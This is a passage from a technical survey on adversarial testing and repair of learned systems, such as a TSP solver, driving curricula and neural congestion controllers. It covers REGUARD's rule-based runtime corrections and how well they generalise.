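On standard problems, ACEvo's solver roughly matched the best of the other solvers and was narrowly ahead at 600 to 900 cities. It had a clear lead only on the hard problems, which came from ACEvo's own generator, and even that lead nearly vanished at 1,000 cities. A 1991 public library of routing problems is a fairer test, and ACEvo's solver was best or tied for best on 56 of its 63 problems, though often by a small margin. The adversarial feedback seemed to help. When Duan and colleagues removed it, the solver's gap on hard problems rose from 8.10% to 11.43%.

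### Choosing instances by what they teach

The hardest instances aren't necessarily the best ones to train on. *Lamarck's Driving School* describes a search that selects traffic scenarios by how well a driving program performs after training on them, not by how severe they are. Each candidate is a mix of scenarios. A driving program trains on each mix for 25,000 steps and is then tested on separate scenarios. The search keeps the mixes that produced the best programs, and the next generation starts with those programs' skills.

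The search ran for 12 generations with ten mixes in each. The successful mixes used fast, dense traffic in the middle of training, then sparse traffic on awkward roads, and ended with a calm stage, so they didn't get steadily harder. This is some evidence against relying on the exam effect in driving.

With evolved mixes, the best driver succeeded on 65 of 83 held-out scenarios from a second dataset (78.31%), compared with 47 (56.63%) when random selection replaced the evolutionary search. The choice of test scenarios can't explain so large a difference, but each version was run only once. The random version also did worse than ordinary training on recorded traffic, which averaged 65.54% over five runs, so it may have been an unlucky run or a weak baseline.

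A repeated experiment gave a smaller difference. The researchers turned the evolved mixes into a fixed six-stage schedule and trained five drivers on it. These drivers averaged 69.16% on the same scenarios, while drivers trained on deliberately dangerous traffic averaged 66.51%. Results varied by three or four points between runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The schedule had a clearer lead, 82.7 against 80.1, on an overall score that also included collisions and a second test set.

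### How fixing one weakness can reopen another

Suppose a congestion controller has a single setting, c, the share by which it cuts its sending rate after losing a packet. A wireless link loses packets at random, so cutting the rate there only wastes capacity, and the severity is 100c. On a crowded link, a lost packet means the queue is full, so failing to cut the rate does harm, and the severity is 100(1 − c). In this invented example, the developer retrains the controller on the worst instance after each search:

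| Stage | c | Severity, wireless link | Severity, crowded link | Search finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 90 | 10 | Wireless link |
| After training on the wireless link | 0.1 | 10 | 90 | Crowded link |
| After training on the crowded link | 0.9 | 90 | 10 | Wireless link |

Each repair fixes the failure it targets, but the worst case stays at 90 because the controller *forgets* how to handle the earlier instance, and the process *cycles* between the two. Training on both links at once would lead to c = 0.5 and a worst case of 50. To do well on both, the controller has to tell them apart, for example by checking whether the round-trip time has risen, since a full queue delays packets and random loss does not.

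A neural network has far more settings, but all instances share them, so an update that improves performance on one instance can worsen it on another. Keeping old failures in the training set, as RAISE does, guards against this. Testers can also rerun old failures and ordinary instances after every repair. Gabor and colleagues tested their robot on random layouts but not on the hard layouts from earlier rounds, so their results would not show whether it could still handle those.

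Hè and colleagues saw this kind of harm when they retrained the controllers they had tested with REGUARD. On ordinary traffic, retraining increased the gap between the controller and the best reference by up to 24% for Pensieve, 81% for Park and about fifteenfold for Sage. Park's gap remained tiny, rising from 0.3% to about 0.5% of performance, but Sage's would have risen from 1.7% to roughly 25%.

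The experiment may understate how well retraining can work. The fine-tuning data consisted of traces from the five search methods, with no ordinary traffic mixed in to prevent forgetting. Sage was also fine-tuned on recordings of its own runs, so the data had no examples of BBR doing better on the same traces.

### Correcting the controller while it runs

REGUARD's own repair leaves the neural network unchanged and adds rules that correct some of its actions. It learns them from the reference policies that it used to measure regret:

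1. It runs the controller and the references on the same trace. If the controller's regret is large and the best reference did better from a given point, REGUARD marks the controller's state at that point as risky.
2. It compares the two actions and labels the state "back off" if the controller was too aggressive or "push harder" if it was too cautious. If the comparison is unclear, the label is "abstain".
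3. It runs the controller on ordinary traffic and records the usual range of everything the controller observes, such as delay and loss.
4. A rule-learning program then looks for combinations of unusually high or low observations that predict each label.

One rule for Sage applies when packet loss is in the top 5% of its ordinary range, the round-trip time is in the lowest quarter and the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth. The rule makes Sage send more aggressively, because the low round-trip time suggests that the queue is not full. The controller with one setting could not distinguish packet loss with a full queue from packet loss without one. If the three conditions were independent, they would occur together in only about one in 800 ordinary observations, so the rule would seldom interfere with normal operation.

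REGUARD changes a controller's action only when a rule applies. For Sage, it changes the action by a small fixed step. For Pensieve, the rules limit video quality, and REGUARD picks the allowed option that Pensieve scores highest. One rule allows only the lowest quality when recent downloads have been very slow. For Park, one rule checks whether a small job has arrived while a slow server has a backlog and a fast one is nearly free. Other rules then determine which servers Park may use.

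The comparison in step 2 is more reliable for Park than for Sage, because Park and its references start from copies of the same simulated moment. Sage and BBR run in separate emulated networks, so their queues and sending rates soon differ, and BBR's exact action could be wrong in Sage's situation. Learning only the direction of the correction, as REGUARD does, is safer.

After one round, the rules removed 85% of the gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park, measured on held-out traces from the same search. On ordinary traffic, the gaps shrank by 19% to 36% instead of growing as they had with retraining. Checking the rules added little time. Sage has to decide every 10 milliseconds, and the share of that time it used rose from 41% to about half.

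### Repairs that fit the search

These results don't show whether the rules fixed the controllers or only handle the kind of trace REGUARD tends to produce. Held-out traces from the same search can't settle this, because they are likely to be of the same kind. Testing ACEvo's solver on ACEvo's hard problems has the same weakness.

One check is to test the repaired system on failures from other search methods. Hè and colleagues did this, with uneven results:

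| Controller | Source of the test traces | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sage | Genet | 98.5% |
| Sage | Gilad and colleagues' search | 90.1% |
| Pensieve | Random sampling | 75.2% |
| Park | Gilad and colleagues' search | 68.2% |
| Park | INDAGO | 36.0% |
| Pensieve | INDAGO | 22.1% |

The lowest figure partly reflects how little there was to repair, since INDAGO's traces for Pensieve were barely harder than ordinary traffic. The rules clearly also work on traces other than the ones that produced them, especially for Sage.

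The other check is to search again, this time against the repaired system. REGUARD does this in every round and then learns a new set of rules from the data of all rounds so far. This keeps the earlier failures in the training data and avoids adding patches that contradict one another. The average gap that each new search found was:

| Controller | No rules | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Ordinary traffic |
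|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage, performance lost | 63.8% | 15.3% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Park, extra completion time | 33.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Pensieve, logarithm of the gap in viewing quality | 4.84 | 1.93 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

Park starts at 33.5% here but at 43.5% in the main experiment, and the paper does not explain the difference. For all three controllers, most of the improvement remained under a new search, which is stronger evidence than a test on old traces. If the rules had only replaced one weakness with another that this search could easily find, the gap would have stayed large.

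Even so, 3.8% is only a lower limit on how badly the protected version of Sage can do. The same search program looked for failures in every round, and it may have missed the same ones each time. Using several search methods helps only if they can find different failures. In the Sage tests, REGUARD varied only the bandwidth, delay and loss on a link that Sage had to itself. Such tests would not reveal a failure that needs a second connection on the same link, like the one Ahmed and colleagues found in BBR.

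These checks would also miss any weakness that Sage shares with all three of BBR, CUBIC and NewReno, because the rules push Sage toward their behaviour and REGUARD measures regret against the same three references. A tester could keep one reference out of the repair and use it only for the final evaluation.

After a repair, the tester has to estimate the failure probability p again, and the old biased distribution may no longer be suitable. If the tester built it around failures in fog and the repair removed them, most new runs would take place in fog that is now safe, and few would reach the remaining failures. The estimate would probably be too low, making the repair look more successful than it was. To avoid this, the tester can search the repaired system first and build a new biased distribution from whatever failures remain.
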